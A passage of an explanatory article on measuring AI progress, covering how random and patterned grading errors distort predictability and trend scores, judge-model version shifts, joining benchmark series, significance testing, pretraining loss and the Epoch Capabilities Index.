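When the chance of success differs between items, two attempts at each item are enough to estimate the limit. If the probability of success on an item is p, the best expected Brier score is p(1 − p), and two attempts give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). So the lowest achievable Brier score is half the share of items on which the two results differ. If they differ on 18% of items, for example, no predictor can be expected to do better than 0.09. (Some of those differences may come from an inconsistent grader, which limits the measured result in the same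 way.)

Multiple-choice questions add their own randomness. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and nobody can predict on which questions. Zhou and colleagues rate how hard each question is to guess and also give this rating to the predictor. The rating helps the predictor estimate how many guesses will succeed, though not which ones.

### Random grading errors hide predictability

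Suppose a predictor always knows whether the candidate's answer will be correct, but 8% of the labels are wrong at random. The predictor's forecasts will match 92% of the labels, so its measured accuracy will be 92%. The damage to AUROC is often much greater, and it grows as the candidate improves:

| Candidate's true score | Measured accuracy of a perfect predictor | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
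| 50% | 92% | 0.92 |
| 75% | 92% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.78 |
| 98% | 92% | 0.59 |

In the last row, most of the recorded failures are correct answers that the grader mislabelled. Of every 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong, and the grader rejects about 18 of those, but it also rejects about 78 of the 980 correct answers. The predictor cannot foresee those 78 because nothing about the question or the candidate caused them. So if the rate of labelling errors stays fixed, a model that becomes almost perfect will appear almost unpredictable.

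If the error rate e is known and the errors really are random, correcting the measured accuracy is easy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

A measured accuracy of 80% with 8% label errors becomes 0.72/0.84, or about 86%.

Wrong answer keys also make very strict error limits hard to verify. About 2.9% of the answer keys in MMLU are wrong, according to the estimate in an earlier section. If a predictor can't tell which questions those are, even a perfect candidate will seem to fail on about 2.9% of the questions the predictor accepts. Such a benchmark can't establish that a model's error rate is below 1% on any large group of questions, which is the kind of assurance that high-stakes uses need.

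### Patterned grading errors inflate it

Grading errors that follow a pattern have the opposite effect, because a predictor can learn them. For example, a candidate might answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, with nothing in the questions to indicate which ones. An overly strict answer key rejects every answer to the 200 questions that ask for a decimal number, but grades the other 800 correctly.

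The predictor soon learns to forecast failure whenever a question asks for a decimal. Scored against the key, and then against the truth, it gets:

| | Against the key | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 68% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.128 | 0.288 |

The predictor appears to outperform every baseline in *PredictaBoard*, but it has learned only about the answer key. Its forecasts are less accurate than always predicting success, which would be right 80% of the time. A company that relied on it would stop using the model for 200 questions that the model answers as well as any others.

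More training data makes this problem worse, if anything, because the predictor will learn the patterns in the grader's labels more exactly. Holding out some of the questions doesn't help either, because the same grader labels them. Instead, experts can label a random sample of the held-out answers, and the forecasts can be scored against those labels. The sample can be reused for any number of predictors, as long as the candidate stays the same.

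A judge's patterns are harder to see than a rule about decimals. A judge might be lenient on medical questions or harsh on long answers, and the question's text often reveals both the subject and the likely length of the answer. A model trained to forecast its own grades could learn these patterns. That is fine for a company that only wants to know what the judge will decide, but a user of the model needs to know whether the answer will be right.

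### Repeated attempts and Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It measures consistency directly, without a success predictor. The benchmark has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of one original and three close variations. The team excluded tasks that ask for an image, so that every answer would be text that a grader could mark objectively. For example, one question asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign, in order and separated by semicolons, and the expected answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue".

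A model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and solved every family at least once. But under this rule they passed only 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

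Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general. It is still useful for studying how failures are distributed.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed 92.4% of families. If each attempt had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families, so its failures must be concentrated in a few of them. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a 96% to 98% success rate can fail most long tasks because errors accumulate from step to step. Errors that cluster like this accumulate more slowly than independent errors would.

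Clustering also makes failures more predictable, at least in principle. Suppose all of Astra's failures fell in the same 7.6% of families. A predictor that could identify those families would have an AUROC of about 0.97. It could remove almost every failure by rejecting 7.6% of the questions.

Finding those families from the questions alone could be difficult. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all the models' wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, but Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. A predictor based only on whether a question has an image would get an AUROC of roughly 0.58.

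### Grader errors over many attempts

When a model must pass every attempt, small grading errors add up quickly. Consider a model that never makes a mistake and a grader that occasionally rejects a correct answer, independently each time:

| Grader's sensitivity | Passes one attempt | Passes all of 10 | Passes all of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

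If a grader accepts 99% of correct answers, a perfect model would pass only 85% of families, which is close to the average for the top five models. Wrong acceptances add up too, but they affect whether a model ever appears to succeed. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that always fails will still pass at least once in ten attempts on nearly 10% of items. An inconsistent grader therefore widens the apparent gap between what a model can do once and what it can do every time. This gap is the main quantity that Kelly and colleagues report.

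Independent errors can't explain Astra's results, though, because they would have lowered its family score much further for the same single-attempt score. A few wrong answer keys would fit better. Ten wrong keys, each in a different family, would limit a perfect model to 98.2% on single attempts and 92.6% on families, close to Astra's 97.8% and 92.4%. Solving every family at least once wouldn't rule this out if one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough.

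There is no evidence that the keys are this bad. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, so mistakes in those keys should be rare. A model with ten real blind spots would get the same two scores. Wrong keys would also affect all the models about equally, so they can't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families and Astra passed 92.4%.

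But the example needs only ten wrong keys, which would be under 2% of the benchmark, a smaller share than the estimate for MMLU. Selecting questions that models fail also tends to select questions with wrong keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. The obvious way to check for wrong keys is to examine the questions that every leading model fails on every attempt. Outsiders can do this only for the 112 public questions, because Google DeepMind keeps the other 432 private to stop developers from training on them.

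## Reading progress through an imperfect grader

As models improve, a growing share of their recorded failures are really the grader's mistakes. A grader that never changes can therefore still distort a trend. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.8, and two releases of a model with true scores of 90% and 98%:

| | Older release | Newer release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
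| True score | 90% | 98% | +8 points |
| Raw score | 87.5% | 93.5% | +6 points |
| Wrong outputs | 10% | 2% | 5 times fewer |
| Rejected outputs | 12.5% | 6.5% | 1.9 times fewer |
| Correct outputs among those rejected | 36% | 75% | |

The gain in points shrinks by a quarter because the grader's J is 0.75. The number of failures is a different matter:

share rejected = (1 − sensitivity) + J × share wrong

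In this example, the grader's rejection rate is 5% plus three quarters of the share of outputs that are wrong, and the 5% remains however good the model becomes. This constant hardly matters for a weak model. If the share of wrong outputs falls from 60% to 52%, a 13% reduction, the rejection rate falls by 12%. But when only 2% of outputs are wrong, the constant 5% makes up most of what the grader rejects.

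This can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose each release halves the errors of the one before:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Rejected outputs | 20% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 6.9% | 5.9% |

The fifth release makes half as many errors as the fourth, but the grader rejects only 14% fewer of its outputs.

Small differences also have the largest practical effect at the top of the scale. If a job takes ten independent steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right finishes 35% of jobs, and one that gets 98% right finishes 82%. Someone who took the raw scores at face value would expect 26% and 51%.

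### When the grader changes between releases

Judges get replaced, because providers retire old models and evaluators want better ones. Yang and colleagues kept the candidates' responses fixed and changed only the judge. On four datasets, they used Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 as judges.

A newer or larger judge was often no more accurate. On the three datasets of paired answers, only two of 18 steps to the next newer or larger judge clearly changed accuracy after a correction for multiple tests, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. Between adjacent MiniMax releases, accuracy on these datasets changed by at most 2.2 points. On PandaLM, a broad set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model was right 76.9% of the time and the smallest 77.9%.

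Two judges that are each right 80% of the time can still make different mistakes, and so favour different candidates. Yang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy rather than the candidates' scores, so their results don't show how much a leaderboard would have changed.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight judges gave the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column subtracts the turnover they saw when one version scored the proposals twice.

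| Judge update | Shift in average score | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Two of these three judges became more lenient, although people often assume that newer judges are harsher. The worst failure is also not visible in the average. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but wrote a different and relevant justification for each. It worked normally on code review.

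The update to the Gemma judge is more worrying for anyone tracking progress. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, although the average shift was close to zero. If it were also stricter on the outputs of weak models and more lenient on those of strong models, later models would appear to have improved more than they would have under the old version.

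Changing the rating scale can change a model's score even when the judge stays the same. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded answers on several numerical scales, and the study converted the scores to a common range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, GPT-5-mini's own answers scored 96.4 on a five-point scale and 87.1 on a narrower one. The eight candidates ranked in the same order on every scale. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.1 on the five-point scale, so comparing that score with GPT-5-mini's 87.1 on the narrower scale would put the two models in the wrong order.

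Rankings aren't always this stable. *Omni-Persona* (2026) regraded 11 models' answers with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-5.4-mini, and most scores on answerable questions fell. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.91 on the benchmark's calibrated accuracy but only 0.66 on the share of answerable questions answered correctly. The correlation may be higher for calibrated accuracy partly because that measure includes unanswerable questions, which a keyword rule marks whichever grader is used.

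### Joining two series

If an evaluator has kept the old outputs, joining an old series of scores to a new one is fairly cheap:

1. Regrade the old models' outputs with the new grader.
2. Run the old grader again on a sample of them, to see how much it disagrees with itself.
3. Keep only the items that appear in both versions of the benchmark and that both graders could mark.
4. Have experts label a sample of the outputs on which the graders disagree. On a pass-or-fail task, exactly one grader is right about each of these, so they show which grader is more accurate.
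5. Publish both versions of every score that exists in both, and mark the break on any chart.

Here is an invented case in which the first step changes the conclusion:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 78% |
| Newer model | 66% | 74% |

Scores from either grader alone show a 4-point loss, but a chart that joined the published scores, 70% from the old grader and 74% from the new one, would show a 4-point gain.

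Regrading one old model and shifting the rest of the old series by the same amount works only if the two graders have the same J. Suppose the old grader is the one from the start of this section and the new one has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95. The measured score of a model with a true score of 60% drops from 65% to 60.8%, while that of a model with a true score of 90% rises from 87.5% to 88.7%. If each grader's error rates are the same for every candidate, the two sets of scores lie on a straight line, so regrading two old models at different levels is enough to convert the rest.

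Real judges may be less predictable. Zhang and Yang could correct roughly three quarters of the average shift for the Qwen update with a formula fitted to 40 or more proposals, but for Gemma the formula usually failed even with 80. For both, a straight line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. If the judge can no longer tell good work from bad, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If the ranking has changed by more than the variation between repeat gradings, the evaluator should regrade everything. If only the average has moved, converting the scores is enough. The thresholds are provisional, since Zhang and Yang settled them after seeing most of their data. When they tried the test on the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it indicated that a conversion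 was enough. On a larger set of proposals, the conversion reduced disagreement about which ones passed the cut-off from 33% to 19%, which is still high.

The third step matters because graders often skip different items. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), each judge left out the responses it couldn't verify or counted as refusals. One judge dropped 233 of the 2,000 answers from Llama 2 7B, so the two judges' error rates cover slightly different sets of answers. Benchmark revisions such as those to FrontierMath and SWE-bench cause the same problem on a larger scale.

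If the old outputs are gone and the old model is no longer available, the honest option is to start a new series.

### Is one model really better than another?

Evaluators should compare two models on the same items, because much of the luck in a score comes from how hard the items happen to be. Suppose a grader accepts 880 of model A's 1,000 outputs and 905 of model B's. B leads by 2.5 percentage points, but if evaluators treat the outputs as separate samples, the margin of error is 2.7 points, so the lead could be luck.

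But the models had the same verdict on 915 of the items. The grader accepted only B's output on 55 and only A's on 30. If the models were equally good in the grader's eyes, those 85 items should split about evenly, like coin tosses, and a split as lopsided as 55 to 30 would happen less than 1% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare judges. The margin of error for the difference is

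1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

where b and c are the two counts of differing items and n is the number of items. Here it is 1.8 points, so B's lead is unlikely to be luck.

So far, this shows only that the grader accepts more of B's work. A difference in the grader's error rates on the two models could explain B's lead. If its sensitivity is 0.95 on B's outputs and its specificity is 0.8 on both models' outputs, B has a true score of 94%. A would have the same true score if the grader's sensitivity on A's outputs were 0.923. That difference of 0.027 is small compared with those Fiedler found between two models of similar ability. Ruling it out by measuring sensitivity separately for each model would take more than 600 outputs from each that experts had labelled correct.

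It's usually better to have experts label both models' outputs on the same items and then correct the difference between the models directly. For each item, the grader's difference is 1 if it accepts only B's output, −1 if it accepts only A's, and 0 otherwise. The experts' labels give a difference the same way, and PPI++ can combine the two. This allows for separate error rates without estimating them.

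The 85 items with differing verdicts are the obvious ones to check first, but checking them isn't enough, because the grader may have accepted both outputs on other items where one is wrong. Suppose the experts check 100 of the other 915 items and find no such error. By the rule of three, there could still be about 27 among the 915, which is more than B's lead of 25. They would all have to favour A to cancel the lead, so B is probably better, but the check doesn't prove it.

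### Pretraining loss

Some measures of progress avoid graders altogether. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. To measure how well a model has learned this, researchers show it text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it gives to each actual next token (a word or part of one). The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is

loss = −average of log(probability of the actual next token)

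Lower is better. The text itself supplies every right answer, so nobody has to judge an output.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's figures as a first step. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

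Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates that the decline became four to ten times as fast, depending on how it fits the trend.

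The main thing missing from loss is everything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but makes this objection to using it alone as a limit on development. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with an index of scores on many benchmarks:

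| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score, so ranking models by loss can put two of them in the wrong order.

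Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. Ivanov predicted the benchmark index of each of 19 open-weight reasoning models from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best open-weight models overall (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which is some evidence against the worry that OpenAI's choice of code skews its trend.

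Loss also depends on details unrelated to ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and that its figures may not adjust for this. If a text splits into 950 longer tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than two years of improvement at the pre-2026 rate. Ivanov adjusted for the change in tokenization. Different companies also test on their own private code, so we can compare only the slopes of their curves.

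### Scales that join many benchmarks

The index in Kaplan's comparison is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on work by Ho and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, chosen to fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

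*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, notes that because of this, not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. A model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one links the models tested on only one of them. When an old benchmark gets too easy, harder ones can replace it without breaking the series.

Using many benchmarks dilutes the errors of any one grader, but the formula assumes that scores can approach 100%. With the grader from the start of this section, they can't exceed 95%. Ability on this scale depends on log(score / (1 − score)), which rises by 1.69 when a model's true score improves from 90% to 98%. The corresponding raw scores, 87.5% and 93.5%, give a rise of only 0.72. The grader therefore reduces the measured gain in points by a quarter, but the measured gain in ability by more than half. Harder benchmarks reduce this problem because models' scores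 are further from the top.

Refitting the scale also changes the scores. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06 in one analysis and 153.99 in another. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is a reason to take both ends of a trend from the same version of the scale.

A trend in the best score can also mislead about who is improving. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this acceleration was in OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time, and that Anthropic's models accelerated only in late 2025.

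An index covers only what somebody chose to test. In a separate analysis by Epoch AI, progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures of capability, but not on the fourth, which is based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on.

### Real outcomes

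The least artificial measure of progress is what people manage to do with a model. But those outcomes also depend on prices, tools, how many people use the model, and how well they use it, so outcomes can improve while the model stays the same.

They may also move at a very different rate from benchmark scores. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that a moderate recent rise in ECI came with a large increase in the useful work that AI does in AI research. Perhaps many tasks become worth handing over to a model once it is reliable enough, so an index could rise smoothly while the practical effect jumped. However, the speedup in research is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same laboratory without AI.

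### When a score stops rising

A flat score can mean that the models have stopped improving or that the grader can no longer detect improvement. A model whose true accuracy improves from 98% to 99.5% makes a quarter as many errors, but its raw score from the grader used throughout this section rises only from 93.5% to 94.6%. If the two scores come from separate samples of 1,000 items, that increase is within the margin of error.

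Experts can often distinguish the two explanations by relabeling 30 random rejected outputs. If the models have stalled at around 94% and the grader is good, almost none of the 30 should be correct. If the true score is 98% and the grader is the one above, about 23 should be correct. This takes far fewer labels than measuring specificity, because the experts label only outputs that the grader has already rejected.

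A score can also stop rising well below the grader's ceiling. If the grader's sensitivity fell from 0.95 to 0.89 as outputs became longer or more unusual, the drop would hide the whole rise in true accuracy from 90% to 98%. Experts could detect this by relabelling rejected outputs from both the old and the new model, because a much larger share of the new model's would be correct. If instead they find that both models' rejected outputs are wrong equally often, and that the new model's accepted outputs are no more often correct than the old model's, the stall is probably real, at least on those tasks.

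Other measures can help, but they can stall too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Benchmark scores rose greatly over the same period. Someone who relied on loss alone would have thought progress had nearly stopped, when most of it was happening after pretraining.

In 2026 the disagreement reversed. Loss began falling much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching acceleration, according to Techkoll. In a short research note, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that OpenAI's earlier progress came more from improving this ability. The indices would have reflected that improvement all along, but loss did not.

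The benchmarks may also make the newest gains look smaller than they are, as in the ability calculation above. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure. The acceleration in loss could be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together.

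If the benchmarks understate the gains, the newest models should be further ahead on harder items and after expert relabelling than they are on the indices. If instead several improvements merely happened to arrive at about the same time, the loss should soon return to a slower decline.
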